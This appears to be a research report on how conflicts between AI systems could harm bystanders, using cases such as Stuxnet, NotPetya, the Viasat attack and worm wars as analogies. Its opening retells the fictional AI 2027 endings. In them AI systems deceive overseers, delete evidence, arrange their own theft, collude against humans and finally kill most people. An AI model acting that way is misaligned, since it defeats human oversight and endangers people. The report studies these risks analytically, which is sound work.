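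But humans may be unwilling to offer as much as a rival AI system would. If one system informs on another, humans also may not know which to believe. In the AI Futures Project story, the American government has Agent-4 and Elara-3 test each other, and Elara-3 correctly reports that Agent-4 is working against humans. Agent-4 has deleted the clearest evidence and casts suspicion on Elara-3, so human scientists find the results ambiguous. The President shuts Agent-4 down anyway, but by then it has let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it.

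### A winner with no rivals

Weaker systems may also make a deal with the leader that harms people. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), the earlier scenario that the AI Futures Project story follows up, has two endings. In both, a stronger American system bargains with a weaker Chinese one, DeepCent-2, instead of fighting it. DeepCent-2 doesn't care about people in either ending, but the American system does in one of them.

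In the *AI 2027* ending that is better for people, an American company finds that its leading system is working against it and returns to a safer design. This eventually produces Safer-4, whose goals match those of its human overseers. DeepCent-2 secretly offers Safer-4 a deal that would betray the Chinese government. Safer-4 would get most of the resources in space because its side is more powerful, and DeepCent-2 would get the rest. DeepCent-2 would let Safer-4 do almost anything on Earth, and would accept the overthrow of the Chinese government in return for a few per cent more of space.

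Neither system trusts the other, so they design a new one, Consensus-1, mainly to enforce the deal. Both countries gradually replace their AI chips with new ones that can run only Consensus-1, at a pace that gives neither side an advantage if it breaks the agreement. Around 2030, protests in China lead to a bloodless coup, and the government's own AI systems sabotage its attempts to stay in power. Poverty disappears even in developing countries.

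In the other ending, the American company presses on and gets Agent-5, which is designed to gather power for its predecessor, Agent-4. DeepCent-2 recognises what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same, and the two agree to help each other against humans. Each warns its own country's military that the other country is building terrifying weapons. Both governments respond by giving their AI systems factories, robots and weapons.

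A peace treaty follows in 2029, and Consensus-1 replaces both systems. Consensus-1 is a compromise between the aims of the two AI systems, though the public believes it will serve both countries. For a while, people enjoy cures for most diseases and an end to poverty. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 finds that people are in the way of its expanding factories and solar panels. It releases a dozen biological weapons, which kill most people within hours, and sends drones after the survivors.

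The two AI systems avoid war with each other in both endings, and in much the same way. People survive in one ending and die in the other because the stronger system's goals differ. Peace between AI systems removes the danger of spillover, but the terms of that peace can still harm people.

The second ending also casts doubt on the idea that a rival would restrain the winner. Agent-5 has a rival with its own weapons, and that rival helps it deceive people. To protect people, a rival would have to care about them or need their help. Having no rivals could even make a winner gentler. A system that doesn't expect to be attacked doesn't have to sacrifice people for speed, and one that cared about them only slightly might leave them the Earth, which holds a tiny part of the resources in space. Consensus-1 has no rivals and plenty of time, but it doesn't care about people at all.

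DeepCent-2's willingness to settle for little suggests that a weaker system that cares about people might still be able to protect them. Suppose it has a 10% chance of winning a war and could therefore demand roughly a tenth of all resources. It might offer to give up nearly all of its share of space in return for the Earth, and a rival that cared only about the total amount of resources it got should accept. The rival would demand more if it wanted the Earth's factories and minerals to begin its expansion. If the gap were so large that the caring system could neither win nor do any damage, it would have nothing to trade. A power gap may therefore be most dangerous to people when an indifferent system is far ahead of every system that cares about them.

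These endings are fiction, so they can't show how likely any of this is. The original's writers drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but they acknowledge that their happier ending makes optimistic technical assumptions. The follow-up's author first tried an ending without Consensus-1, then one in which Consensus-1 upheld the interests of many nations, and ran into problems with both. He was surprised to end up so close to the original's happier ending, and wasn't sure whether that reflected something about the world or his own lack of imagination. He also let the deal hold partly because a world war would have been harder to model.

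An AI system that wins a conflict and serves people may still serve only some of them. In the happier ending of *AI 2027*, a small committee of officials and company leaders controls Safer-4. The committee uses its power largely for the good of the world, but *AI 2027* leaves open whether it ever gives that power up. Some members might want to share it, and could alert Congress if others tried to seize control. Others might try to keep it out of ambition, or because they fear that a superintelligent investigator would uncover their past crimes. If they took control, they could probably keep it indefinitely, because no AI system would be left to oppose them.

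## What does Stuxnet show about one-sided attacks?

People usually cite Stuxnet as evidence that a strong attacker can disable a weaker opponent without hurting outsiders. Most analysts attribute the worm to the United States and Israel, which had far more skill and money for the attack than Iran had for its defence. The worm spread to computers in more than 150 countries but seems to have broken machinery in only one plant. However, the operation took years, and Iran soon replaced the centrifuges it lost.

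### The operation at Natanz

A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas, which separates the lighter atoms that reactors and bombs need from the heavier ones. Iran's main enrichment plant, near Natanz, ran thousands of IR-1 centrifuges. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes the IR-1 as an obsolete European design that Iran could never run reliably. Iran made up for this by building centrifuges faster than they broke. When one began to vibrate, a protection system closed the valves around it, and workers could replace it while the others kept running.

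The attackers exploited this fragility in two ways. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, reports signs that the attackers were developing the worm's earliest known version by November 2005 and had released it by November 2007. This version took over the controllers that ran the protection system and closed valves so that gas kept entering the centrifuges but couldn't get out. The rising pressure put extra stress on the spinning rotors.

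To hide this, the program recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings before each attack and replayed them in a loop, so the operators' screens and the automatic alarms showed nothing unusual. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) notes that this version attacked only six of the 18 cascades (linked groups of centrifuges) in one section of the plant. That could have damaged many centrifuges without destroying enough to make the operators suspicious.

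The plant's controllers had no internet connection, so somebody had to carry the program inside. Langner thinks the first version probably travelled on an engineer's portable computer or a USB stick. In 2009 the attackers released a new version that could copy itself between computers, perhaps because they had lost their direct route into the plant. The security company Symantec traced this version to infections at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. According to Langner, the attackers got in through contractors, who were much easier to infect than the plant and later connected their own equipment to its most critical systems.

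On each computer it reached, the new version looked for the software that engineers use to program a certain make of controller. If it found a controller, it checked the model and the attached equipment. It proceeded only if there were at least 33 frequency converters, which set the speed of electric motors, made by a particular Finnish or Iranian manufacturer. Then it monitored the motors for about 13 days to confirm that they were running at the expected speeds.

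After that, it raised the speed for 15 minutes, aiming for 1,410 turns a second instead of the usual 1,064 or so, and then let the motors return to normal. About 27 days later, it spent 50 minutes slowing them almost to a stop and starting them again. The cycle then repeated. Each time a rotor speeds up or slows down, it passes through speeds at which it vibrates strongly and may break.

Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, calculated that an IR-1 centrifuge would probably fly apart at 1,410 turns a second. But Stuxnet increased the speed by only roughly 317 turns a second in 15 minutes. A centrifuge that started at 1,064 would have reached 1,381, and one that started at 1,007, the speed at which Iran often ran them, would have reached 1,324. Vibration might still have destroyed it, but the design fits an attempt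 to raise the failure rate better than an attempt to wreck the whole plant at once.

Langner, who helped uncover the replay of old sensor readings, says that only the earlier attack on the valves used it, although many accounts say the later version did too. The later version suspended the plant's own control program, so the speeds stored in the controller stopped changing. Because the rotors normally run at a constant speed, the frozen numbers looked right. Workers in the hall might have heard the centrifuges slow down if they had taken off their ear protection.

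VirusBlokAda, a small Belarusian antivirus company, reported the worm on 17 June 2010. Langner argues that the new version was easier to find because it used several previously unknown Windows flaws and stolen digital certificates, which drew antivirus researchers' attention. Someone had submitted a sample of the first version to a public malware-checking service in 2007, but no antivirus company had understood what it was.

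### How much it infected and how much it broke

By 29 September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60% of them in Iran and the other 40,000 or so elsewhere. Symantec could count only the machines that contacted the attackers' servers, so the real total was probably higher.

Langner thinks contractors caused this spread by carrying the worm to their other clients, whose private networks sometimes stretched across continents. He rejects the popular story that a programming error let the worm escape from Natanz when an engineer plugged a laptop into an infected controller. He says this is impossible because an infected controller held only the payload, not the part that spreads. The worm also sent its creators the name and address of each infected machine, so they could see it reaching outsiders. Langner concludes that they had expected and accepted this.

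The payload did nothing to nearly all these outsiders, but they still had to clean their computers. Two hardware makers also lost the use of certificates that the attackers had stolen to make the worm look like legitimate software. Symantec describes the infections outside the target as collateral damage. In this report's terms they are spillover, but very mild for a worm that reached so many machines.

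The damage at Natanz is harder to measure. Albright and colleagues found that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of the 8,692 it had installed. Iran had also disconnected 11 of the 18 cascades in the worst-affected section by February 2010. The speeds written into Stuxnet closely match those of the IR-1 centrifuge, which makes the worm a plausible cause. But Albright and colleagues couldn't confirm that Natanz used the right frequency converters, and they considered bad manufacturing another possible explanation. Iran's president admitted only that software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges.

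Some centrifuges would have broken without Stuxnet. Officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that inspected the plant, told Albright and colleagues that up to 10% could fail in a normal year. At that rate, a plant with 8,692 centrifuges would lose about 430 in six months. If the 1,000 replacements include these ordinary failures, Stuxnet may have destroyed fewer than 600.

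Natanz recovered quickly from Stuxnet. Warrick (2011), in *Iran's Natanz nuclear facility recovered quickly from Stuxnet cyberattack*, reports that inspectors' cameras recorded workers hauling away crates of broken equipment over about six months, and that hundreds of new machines then arrived. Iran's production of enriched uranium rose during the period when most of the breakage seems to have happened, although it stayed well below the centrifuges' theoretical capacity. In November 2010 inspectors reported another, unexplained halt to enrichment, and Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010), in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*, asked whether Stuxnet had caused that too.

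Estimates of the overall effect differ widely. Langner estimates that Stuxnet set Iran's nuclear programme back by two years. The Institute for Science and International Security, in a draft report quoted in Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011), says that Stuxnet slowed the Natanz plant's expansion but did not delay the build-up of enriched uranium. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, argues that the 2009 version was neither very effective nor well timed, and may even have benefited Iran.

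Part of the disagreement is about what to compare. According to a commentary by the Cato Institute, an American think tank, Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. This shows that Stuxnet didn't stop the programme, but nobody can directly measure how much more uranium Iran would have had without the attack.

### What kept the damage so narrow

The attackers knew Natanz extremely well, according to Langner. Albright and colleagues point out that if Natanz was the target, the attackers knew things about its equipment that the UN inspectors did not. This knowledge let them build into the worm a series of checks that hardly any other plant would pass.

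A series of checks can greatly reduce the risk to outsiders. Suppose each of three independent checks would wrongly pass one unrelated machine in a hundred. If a worm infected 100,000 unrelated machines and used only one check, it would attack about 1,000 of them. If it used all three, only one unrelated machine in a million would pass, and the chance of attacking even one of the 100,000 would be less than 10%.

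An AI attacker may find it harder to write such checks. Natanz had an unusual combination of equipment, whereas a rival AI system might run on the same chips and operating system as thousands of other customers' programs. The file holding the rival's trained parameters would be distinctive, but the attacker would have to break in far enough to read it, and the rival could encrypt its copies or alter them slightly. The checks also wouldn't help if the attacker targeted a shared building's power supply or cooling, which serve every customer.

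Information about a target also goes out of date. Iran changed the number of centrifuges and stages in its cascades over time, and Langner says this would have made the attack on the valves useless. Rebuilding a cascade takes months, but an AI system that suspected an attack might reorganise its software in an hour.

Testing made the attack more reliable. Langner argues that the attackers must have built a working group of IR-1 centrifuges and filled it with real uranium gas, because empty centrifuges would have reacted differently. Symantec estimated that the 2009 version could have taken five to ten core programmers, plus managers and testers, about six months. An AI system with a stolen copy of its rival could easily practise attacking the software thousands of times. To test an attack on a power station, it would need similar equipment or a very accurate simulation. If it skipped those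 tests to save time, its mistakes could harm bystanders.

Stuxnet's developers also limited how it could spread. It moved within local networks and on USB sticks instead of trying random internet addresses. A copy on a USB stick deleted itself after infecting three computers, and the worm stopped infecting new machines after 24 June 2012. These limits slowed the worm but didn't keep it inside Iran. If every infected computer passes a worm to three others, it reaches more than 88,000 machines in ten rounds of infection.

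Stuxnet's makers had little control over it once it was released. They could send updates to infected computers that were online, but Langner found no function that would have let them remove the harmful code from an infected controller. In August 2010 Iran blocked the worm's communications, and from then on it ran entirely on its own. Its makers therefore had to decide in advance what it should spare. An AI agent carrying out an attack could recognise a hospital that its makers hadn't thought of and leave it alone, but it could also decide that a limit was getting in the way of its task.

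Built-in limits protect bystanders only if the attacker is willing to miss some of its targets. Stuxnet's developers could accept missing some because they wanted to slow a programme, which didn't require breaking every centrifuge. An AI system that feared retaliation from any surviving copy of its rival would have a reason to let its worm spread further and never expire.

Secrecy was another reason for restraint. Langner calculates that the attackers could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges per infected controller by letting the pressure rise until the gas turned solid. Iranian engineers would then have found the cause fairly easily. He thinks the attackers preferred to wear the centrifuges out gradually, so that the engineers would blame their own work. The 2009 version took greater risks, and he suggests that the attackers had become less worried about discovery and more interested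 in learning what such weapons could do.

In A. Nobody's Silent War, the winner destroys its rival and still passes the failure off as an accident. On Langner's account, the attackers behind Stuxnet had to choose between doing heavy damage and staying hidden. A superintelligent attacker might be able to do both, but Stuxnet provides no evidence that it could. Once a system is ready to finish its rival in a single strike, it no longer needs to limit the damage to stay hidden.

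### Does cyber attack favour the strong?

Lindsay (2013), in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare*, argues from the Stuxnet case that such weapons are so complex that attacking is less easy, and defending more feasible, than people generally assume. Before Stuxnet, many people worried most about weak attackers. The influential Cyber Revolution thesis, which Lindsay disputes, holds that the internet lets weak states and groups threaten strong ones because attacking is getting easier, defending is getting harder, and anonymous attackers are difficult to punish.

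If this is right, an attack as precise as Stuxnet is mainly an option for the strong, which supports the idea that a power gap makes a clean attack more likely. But Lindsay claims only that cyber weapons add marginally to the power of strong states over weak ones, and he emphasises the social and technical uncertainties of using them. The United States could probably have destroyed Natanz with bombs, and Stuxnet was a quieter way to do less damage.

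Lindsay adds that cyber attacks are most attractive when deterrence is working. A state that doesn't want an open war may choose sabotage because it expects the victim to avoid open war too. This weakens the comparison with AI systems that fight for survival. Stuxnet stayed limited when both sides had good reasons not to escalate, and an AI system that expects its opponent to delete it may not have those reasons.

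Other scholars are more worried about cyber weapons. Lucas Kello warned of their dangers for statecraft in *The Meaning of the Cyber Revolution* (2013), and he and Lindsay later debated the question in *A Cyber Disagreement*. Langner also doubts that only states can use the methods Stuxnet introduced. He agrees that Stuxnet needed the resources of a state, above all for spying and testing. But an attacker that didn't mind being noticed or sometimes failing could apply the same techniques to ordinary power stations and chemical plants, many of which use the same standard equipment.

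The distinction between precise and crude attacks matters to bystanders because a weak AI system might be unable to sabotage a particular rival, yet still be able to damage many poorly defended plants that have nothing to do with the conflict. A power gap would then help the stronger side attack precisely without preventing the weaker side from attacking crudely.

Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, presents a cost-benefit analysis of Stuxnet and gives three reasons to doubt that attackers have the advantage. First, a fair comparison has to include what each side gains as well as what it spends. Second, success depends heavily on how well each organisation manages complex technology. Third, attackers lose much of their advantage when they try to damage physical equipment instead of breaking into information networks.

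She estimates that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran. A policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, based on her article, calls the operation relatively ineffective. It also argues that attackers often seem to have the advantage because their goals are fairly simple and defenders manage their systems badly.

An attack can make sense to the attacker even if it costs more than the defender spends on repairs. Suppose an operation costs 100 and the damage costs 40 to repair. If the attacker values the resulting delay at 250, it comes out 150 ahead and may attack again, but if it values the delay at only 60, it loses 40. Stuxnet's attackers may have placed a high value on delaying an Iranian bomb by a few months, and Langner suggests that they also valued what they learned about a new kind of weapon.

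Advanced AI could change several of these numbers. Skilled programmers and analysts account for much of the cost of an operation like Stuxnet, and AI systems might do their work much more cheaply. AI could also help defenders manage their systems better. In the brief, Slayton attributes many successful attacks to poor management. Attackers would still face physical obstacles, such as having to build centrifuges to test on or wait for a contractor to visit the plant.

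Slayton's third point suggests that Stuxnet may make attacks between AI systems look harder than they would be. If the target is software, the attacker doesn't need to understand valves and rotors. It can delete files or steal passwords, which is closer to the information theft that attackers are already good at. An attacker that goes after the target's electricity or cooling faces many of the same difficulties as Stuxnet's creators.

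### How far the comparison with AI holds

About four years passed between the first signs of Stuxnet's development and the wave of broken centrifuges at Natanz. Symantec found that the 2009 and 2010 versions made their first infection an average of 19 days after the code was finished, and one took 12 hours. The slower steps included gathering intelligence, building test equipment and waiting for people to carry the worm into the plant. An AI attacker could shorten some of the four years, and might be able to skip most of the slower steps if it were connected to the same networks as the AI it was attacking.

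Long preparation would be a serious problem for an attacker whose rival keeps improving. If the rival's ability doubles every six months, an attacker that needs four years to prepare will face a system 256 times as capable as the one it first studied. Natanz also changed, but its centrifuges did not get better at detecting intruders.

Centrifuges also can't move or fight back, and the plant's operators didn't know for months, perhaps years, that it was under attack. A member of Iran's computer emergency team told Langner that the team ran no tests of its own in 2010 and instead followed the work of foreign researchers. An AI system could inspect its own controllers continuously and might notice within seconds that a reading had stopped changing, so its attacker would have to deceive an opponent much more attentive than a human engineer.

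Stuxnet's effect was temporary, even though its target couldn't defend itself, because Iran had spare centrifuges. In the summer of 2010, Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in storage. Langner therefore thinks that destroying every running centrifuge at once would have delayed Iran no longer than Stuxnet did, which he estimates at two years. He compares this to a 1981 earthquake that wrecked 4,000 Pakistani centrifuges but didn't stop Pakistan from getting the bomb. Hidden backups might protect an AI system in the same way, and they are much cheaper to make than centrifuges.

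A temporary effect might be enough for an AI attacker, however. Stuxnet's creators had no plan to seize Natanz while the centrifuges were broken, but an AI system that disabled its rival for a week could use the time to take over the rival's data centres and change the passwords. The rival's backups might then have nothing to run on. In that case the software attack would be only the first step, and the harm to bystanders would depend largely on how the attacker seized the hardware.

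People on both sides also shaped the outcome. Iranian engineers were used to centrifuges breaking, which made sabotage easier to hide. On the American side, Langner notes that perhaps five to ten senior officials talked to a New York Times reporter about the operation. Copies of one AI system might keep a secret better. Governments also had voters, soldiers and cities to think about, which gave them reasons to prefer a small, deniable attack to a large one. An AI system with its own goals might not have those reasons.

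Stuxnet is therefore fairly good evidence that a capable attacker can damage a chosen target and spare nearly everyone else if it has time to prepare and wants to be careful. The attack was one-sided in that Iran did not resist before the damage occurred, but it is poor evidence that such an attacker can eliminate an opponent, because Iran was able to carry on.

### Sabotage as a way to keep the peace

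Hendrycks and colleagues base their proposed standoff between states, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, on the threat of sabotage. They think rivals would have a strong reason to carry out that threat, because no state can be sure that another would use a dominant AI system kindly, or could even control it.

Stuxnet is their model for the mildest form of sabotage, in which hackers quietly interfere with a training run so that the finished system performs disappointingly. Bystanders would hardly notice such an attack. But Stuxnet did not deter Iran, which could not respond to a threat it didn't know about and went on enriching uranium after the worm became public. A state that wants to deter its rivals has to convince them that it can reach their AI projects, but if it shows them how, they can fix the vulnerability.

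Langner's account suggests a partial way round this problem. A superpower can't display a cyber weapon at a military parade, so he speculates that some of the attackers saw benefits in letting the world find out what they could do. A past operation can prove that a state is skilled without revealing its next method, but it doesn't prove that the state has a way into a particular data centre today.

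Another difficulty is that an attack can take longer to prepare than the delay it causes. If Langner's estimate is right, roughly four years of work delayed Iran by two, so a state would need two teams with staggered attacks to keep the programme from advancing. AI projects may recover much faster, because developers regularly save copies of a model during training and can restart from the last good one. If an operation took six months to prepare and delayed the project by only two weeks, the attacker would need 13 teams to stop all progress. Sabotage that goes unnoticed for a long time could cause a longer delay, since developers may then have to discard months of training.

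Supporters can reply that a short delay may be all a rival needs. A state three months behind could catch up if it slowed the leader by three months, even though the leader lost nothing permanently. Data centres are also large, visible and dependent on outside power, which makes them easier to attack openly if secret sabotage fails.

Stuxnet also strengthens the objection in *Towards mutually assured cooperation* about detecting a decisive lead, since an attacker that needs years to get into a rival's systems can't wait until the lead appears. States would have to plant hostile programs in one another's AI projects long beforehand, and a government that found one during a crisis might take it as the start of a war. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that the United States and China would find it hard to strike each other's AI infrastructure. If that is right, the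 threat of escalation is least believable between those two countries, even though that is where it matters most.

Lindsay's analysis raises a further doubt. If states find cyber attacks most attractive when deterrence already works, secret sabotage depends on other threats, including nuclear ones, to keep the victim from hitting back harder. Such sabotage may be useful within a stable standoff but unable to create one.

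Bystanders would be at risk if states wanted Stuxnet's precision but lacked the time to achieve it. A government that feared losing control of the world within weeks could not spend four years learning the layout of a rival's data centre, and might attack the nearest power station instead.

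## What damage have escaped weapons and rival programs done to outsiders?

Stuxnet left nearly every machine it reached undamaged, but other hostile programs have badly hurt people their makers had no particular reason to attack. Some were weapons that spread past their targets. Others fought rival programs on strangers' computers, much as two AI systems might fight in a shared data centre.

### NotPetya

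In June 2017, attackers took over the update system of M.E.Doc, a tax accounting program that many Ukrainian companies used, and sent out the NotPetya worm. Aviatrix, a security company, attributes the attack to a unit of Russian military intelligence. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*, a grand jury in Pittsburgh indicted six people in October 2020 over NotPetya and other attacks.

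Britain and the United States blamed Russia in 2018. Russia denied responsibility and pointed to infected computers in its own country (Fortune, 2018). The Russian oil company Rosneft was among the victims (Fortune, 2017). Such infections are weak evidence of innocence, because a worm that doesn't check whose computer it is on can easily hit its maker's own country.

The worm spread through networks in two ways, according to a case study from Columbia University's school of international affairs (Columbia SIPA, 2022). It used EternalBlue, a tool that hackers had stolen from the US National Security Agency, to exploit a vulnerability in Windows, and Mimikatz, a tool written by a French researcher, to collect passwords from a computer's memory. Microsoft had released a patch for the vulnerability months earlier, but Smarter MSP, a trade blog, reports that the passwords put even patched computers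 at risk. If a company had patched 99 of its 100 computers, the worm could enter the last one through the vulnerability, find an administrator's password there and use it to log in to the other 99.

This also helps explain how the worm left Ukraine. An international company might have run M.E.Doc on only a few machines in its Ukrainian office, but its internal network linked those machines to its offices in other countries. In a demonstration that Fortune described, NotPetya crossed a test network within minutes, scrambled the files and demanded $300 in Bitcoin. American prosecutors describe it as destructive malware, although it looked like a criminal's attempt to make money.

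The Danish shipping company Maersk, which had nearly a fifth of the world's shipping capacity, had to replace tens of thousands of computers and servers after a worm attacked everything within reach. Smarter MSP says that Maersk recovered thanks to a single backup in Ghana, which the worm missed because a power cut happened to have taken it offline before the attack.

The worm disrupted two hospitals, 60 offices and 18 other sites belonging to Heritage Valley Health System in Pennsylvania. Becker's Hospital Review's *Russian hackers charged in 2017 malware attack against Pennsylvania health system* reports that staff lost access to patients' histories and laboratory records. The clinical computer system was down for a week and the administrative systems for nearly a month.

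The usual estimate of the total damage, $10 billion, comes from the White House. Some of the biggest victims reported these losses, according to a list on Zinio, a digital newsstand: $870 million at the drugmaker Merck, $400 million at FedEx, $384 million at the construction company Saint-Gobain, $300 million at Maersk, $188 million at the snack maker Mondelēz and $129 million at Reckitt Benckiser, a maker of household goods. These add up to about $2.3 billion, so most of the $10 billion must come from other victims or from costs these companies didn't report.

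Even the figures for individual victims are uncertain. The U.S. Department of Justice puts the combined losses of Heritage Valley, the FedEx subsidiary TNT Express and a large American drugmaker at nearly $1 billion. If the drugmaker was Merck, the companies' own figures for Merck and TNT Express alone total $1.27 billion.

Companies that the worm never reached also lost money. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), in *Pirates without Borders*, found that the disruption spread from the infected firms to their customers and amplified the initial drop in profits fourfold. Customers with fewer alternative suppliers lost more. Roland (2020), in *Biggest cyberattack ever caused $15 billion loss to customers*, reports that the study's first version put the customers' losses at $15 billion. That is more than the White House's estimate of all the damage, so the two estimates probably count different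 things. Apart from lining up other suppliers in advance, a bystander could have done little to prevent this kind of loss.

### The attack on Viasat

About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, attackers disabled thousands of modems on KA-SAT, a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat. Ukraine's armed forces and government agencies used some of the modems, but others belonged to households and businesses across Europe.

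According to BTW Media, the attackers got in through badly configured remote-access equipment and reached the part of the network from which Viasat managed its customers' modems. They then sent the modems genuine management commands that overwrote essential data in their memory. The security company SentinelOne later found a program designed to wipe modems and routers and named it AcidRain. Viasat confirmed that AcidRain was consistent with the attack but never published a full technical account.

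*Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, an entry in the legal database of CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated research centre, says the attack affected tens of thousands of customers, including people in Poland, Germany, Britain, France and the Czech Republic. The turbine maker Enercon lost remote monitoring and control of 5,800 wind turbines in Germany for several weeks. *Viasat Ukraine Case Study* puts their combined capacity at 11 gigawatts. BTW Media says nobody has shown that the attack physically damaged the turbines. The loss of remote supervision would have been more dangerous if something else had gone wrong.

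Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, a SentinelOne researcher who studied AcidRain, doubts that the attackers wanted so much damage outside Ukraine. In MIT Technology Review's *Russia hacked an American satellite company one hour before the Ukraine invasion* (2022), he argues that this damage gave the European Union a pretext to react. The attack's military benefit is unclear. A senior Ukrainian official spoke of a "huge loss in communications" at the start of the war but gave no details.

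### What a selective attack does differently

Stuxnet's payload ran only where it found particular equipment. NotPetya had no comparable check, so it could damage any computer it entered. Even a crude check, such as whether a computer's language was set to Ukrainian, might have spared many foreign victims. But NotPetya's makers may have seen little reason to add one. If they wanted to disrupt as much of Ukraine's economy as possible, any business there was a target, and no special equipment distinguished a Ukrainian company's computers from a Danish one's.

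The Viasat attackers limited the damage more, because their commands could only reach modems on one network. That capped the number of direct victims, but it didn't distinguish military users from civilian ones such as wind farms. The attackers might have been able to target only modems in Ukraine, but they would have needed reliable information about each modem's location or owner, and perhaps would have had to accept missing some military users.

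An attack confined to one company can still be serious. In October 2023 an unknown attacker disabled about 600,000 home routers belonging to customers of the internet provider Windstream in 18 American states. CircleID's *Mystery Malware Takes Down 600,000 Windstream Routers in Coordinated Attack* (2024) reports that resetting the routers didn't help and Windstream had to replace them. Researchers quoted by The Record said the attack may have cut some residents off from emergency services and some health workers off from patients' records.

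The harm to outsiders depends on the kind of damage attackers choose as well as on whom they target. If the Viasat attackers had blocked the modems for two hours instead of overwriting their memory, the wind farms would have lost remote control for two hours instead of several weeks. An AI system that needed only enough time to seize its rival's hardware could choose a temporary block too.

### Worms that hunted other worms

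In August 2003 a worm called Blaster was spreading through a vulnerability in Windows. Somebody responded with a second worm, Welchia, which entered through the same vulnerability, deleted Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's patch and restarted the computer. Welchia was set to expire on 1 January 2004.

Welchia's fight with Blaster was one-sided, and its author apparently meant to help. But Welchia searched for computers it could enter by sending huge numbers of short test messages, which swamped the networks it was supposed to protect. ITWeb's *Symantec security response upgrades W32.Welchia.Worm to level four threat* (2003) reports that this traffic kept administrators from cleaning up after Blaster. Rowe (2003), who ran technology services at Oakland University in Michigan, wrote that the worm had effectively stopped all traffic on the university's network, which was also affected by a power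 cut.

Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reports that Welchia nearly halted web services on 50,000 US Navy and Marine Corps computers. The Navy had been testing Microsoft's fix and was about to install it. According to Smarter MSP, Blaster, the worm Welchia was supposed to remove, had never infected the Navy's network. Smarter MSP also says that Air Canada had to check in passengers by hand and that Welchia disrupted the State Department's visa processing.

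Some accounts of the Navy's trouble claim more than the evidence supports. Weaver (2003), a computer scientist writing on a security mailing list, passed on a report that three-quarters of the network was unusable. The Navy told IT World Canada that only the unclassified part of the network was affected, and that earlier statements that it had gone offline were wrong.

Blaster didn't adapt to Welchia, but worm writers in early 2004 did respond to each other. Sven Jaschan, a German teenager, told officials that he created the email worm Netsky to remove two others, MyDoom and Bagle, from infected computers. The people who wrote those two worms objected. Silicon Republic's *It’s war as worm writers trade secret insults in code* (2004) quotes a message hidden in one version of Bagle: "don't ruin our business, wanna start a war?"

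In less than a week, nine new versions of Bagle and three of Netsky appeared. The Register (2004) reports that a new version of MyDoom survived Netsky's attempts to disable it. The programs did attack each other, though The Register raised the possibility that the feud was a smokescreen. In *Update on the war between Bagle and Netsky worm authors*, a post for the security company F-Secure, Alexey found that new versions of Bagle stopped Netsky from running and deleted the settings that restarted it.

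When one worm removed another, the owners of the infected computers gained little, because the remaining worm kept sending itself to more people from their machines. eWeek's *Beating the Bagle, Netsky Plague* (2004) reports that the email security company MessageLabs found one version of Netsky in one of every 19 emails at its peak. Each new version also forced antivirus companies to update their products.

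Alexey thought that somebody else had obtained Netsky's code and was continuing the war. Jaschan himself modified Netsky to make Sasser, a worm that disrupted tens of thousands of computers. DW's *Sasser Creator Charged with Computer Sabotage* (2004) reports that 143 plaintiffs contacted prosecutors. Two years after Jaschan's arrest, one version of Netsky was still the most often reported virus, according to techpartner.news.

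### The contest over cheap devices

Mirai, a program that appeared in August 2016, infected home routers, security cameras and video recorders by trying a list of common passwords. Its operators used the infected devices to flood websites with traffic until the sites stopped working. Antonakakis, April and colleagues tracked Mirai in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, using decoy devices, samples of the program and traffic sent to unused internet addresses. Mirai infected about 64,500 devices in its first 20 hours and briefly reached 600,000 in late November.

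After Mirai's author published its code, rival operators ran their own versions. Each version tried to shut down competing programs, including other versions of Mirai, on any device it entered. The operators also attacked the servers that controlled each other's devices. Antonakakis and colleagues sorted these servers into 93 groups by the commands they issued and found that Mirai had attacked 26 of the groups.

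Mirai's operators needed new kinds of devices to infect, and one version of the malware began to exploit a weakness in routers' remote-management systems. In late November 2016, many Deutsche Telekom customers in Germany lost their internet connection. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks, describes a test in which one of the affected modems was immune to the exploit but froze under even moderate traffic. Mirai's repeated attempts to connect may therefore have disabled modems it couldn't infect, which would mean that a fight over devices can hurt people whose devices neither side captures.

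Mirai's best-known disruption came from its ordinary use rather than from a fight between rivals. In October 2016 it attacked Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, and disrupted access to Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and others. Antonakakis and colleagues think the attacker was probably targeting gaming services and disrupted Dyn's other customers incidentally. Such attacks could have continued even if one operator had defeated all the others.

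Hajime competed with Mirai for many of the same devices, removing existing infections and closing several of the entry points that let rivals in. Herwig, Harvey and colleagues, in *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet*, found no sign that it had attacked anybody up to 2018, other than by spreading itself.

Estimates of Hajime's size depend on the method. *Hajime Botnet Has Compromised Over 300,000 IoT Devices* (Walsh, 2017) takes its figure from the security company Kaspersky. Herwig and colleagues counted only devices active at the same time and found about 40,000 in early 2018, with a peak of nearly 96,000 that May. The median infection lasted about five hours, perhaps because restarting a device removed the program and left the device open to reinfection. Neither Hajime nor Mirai could keep a device permanently under those conditions.

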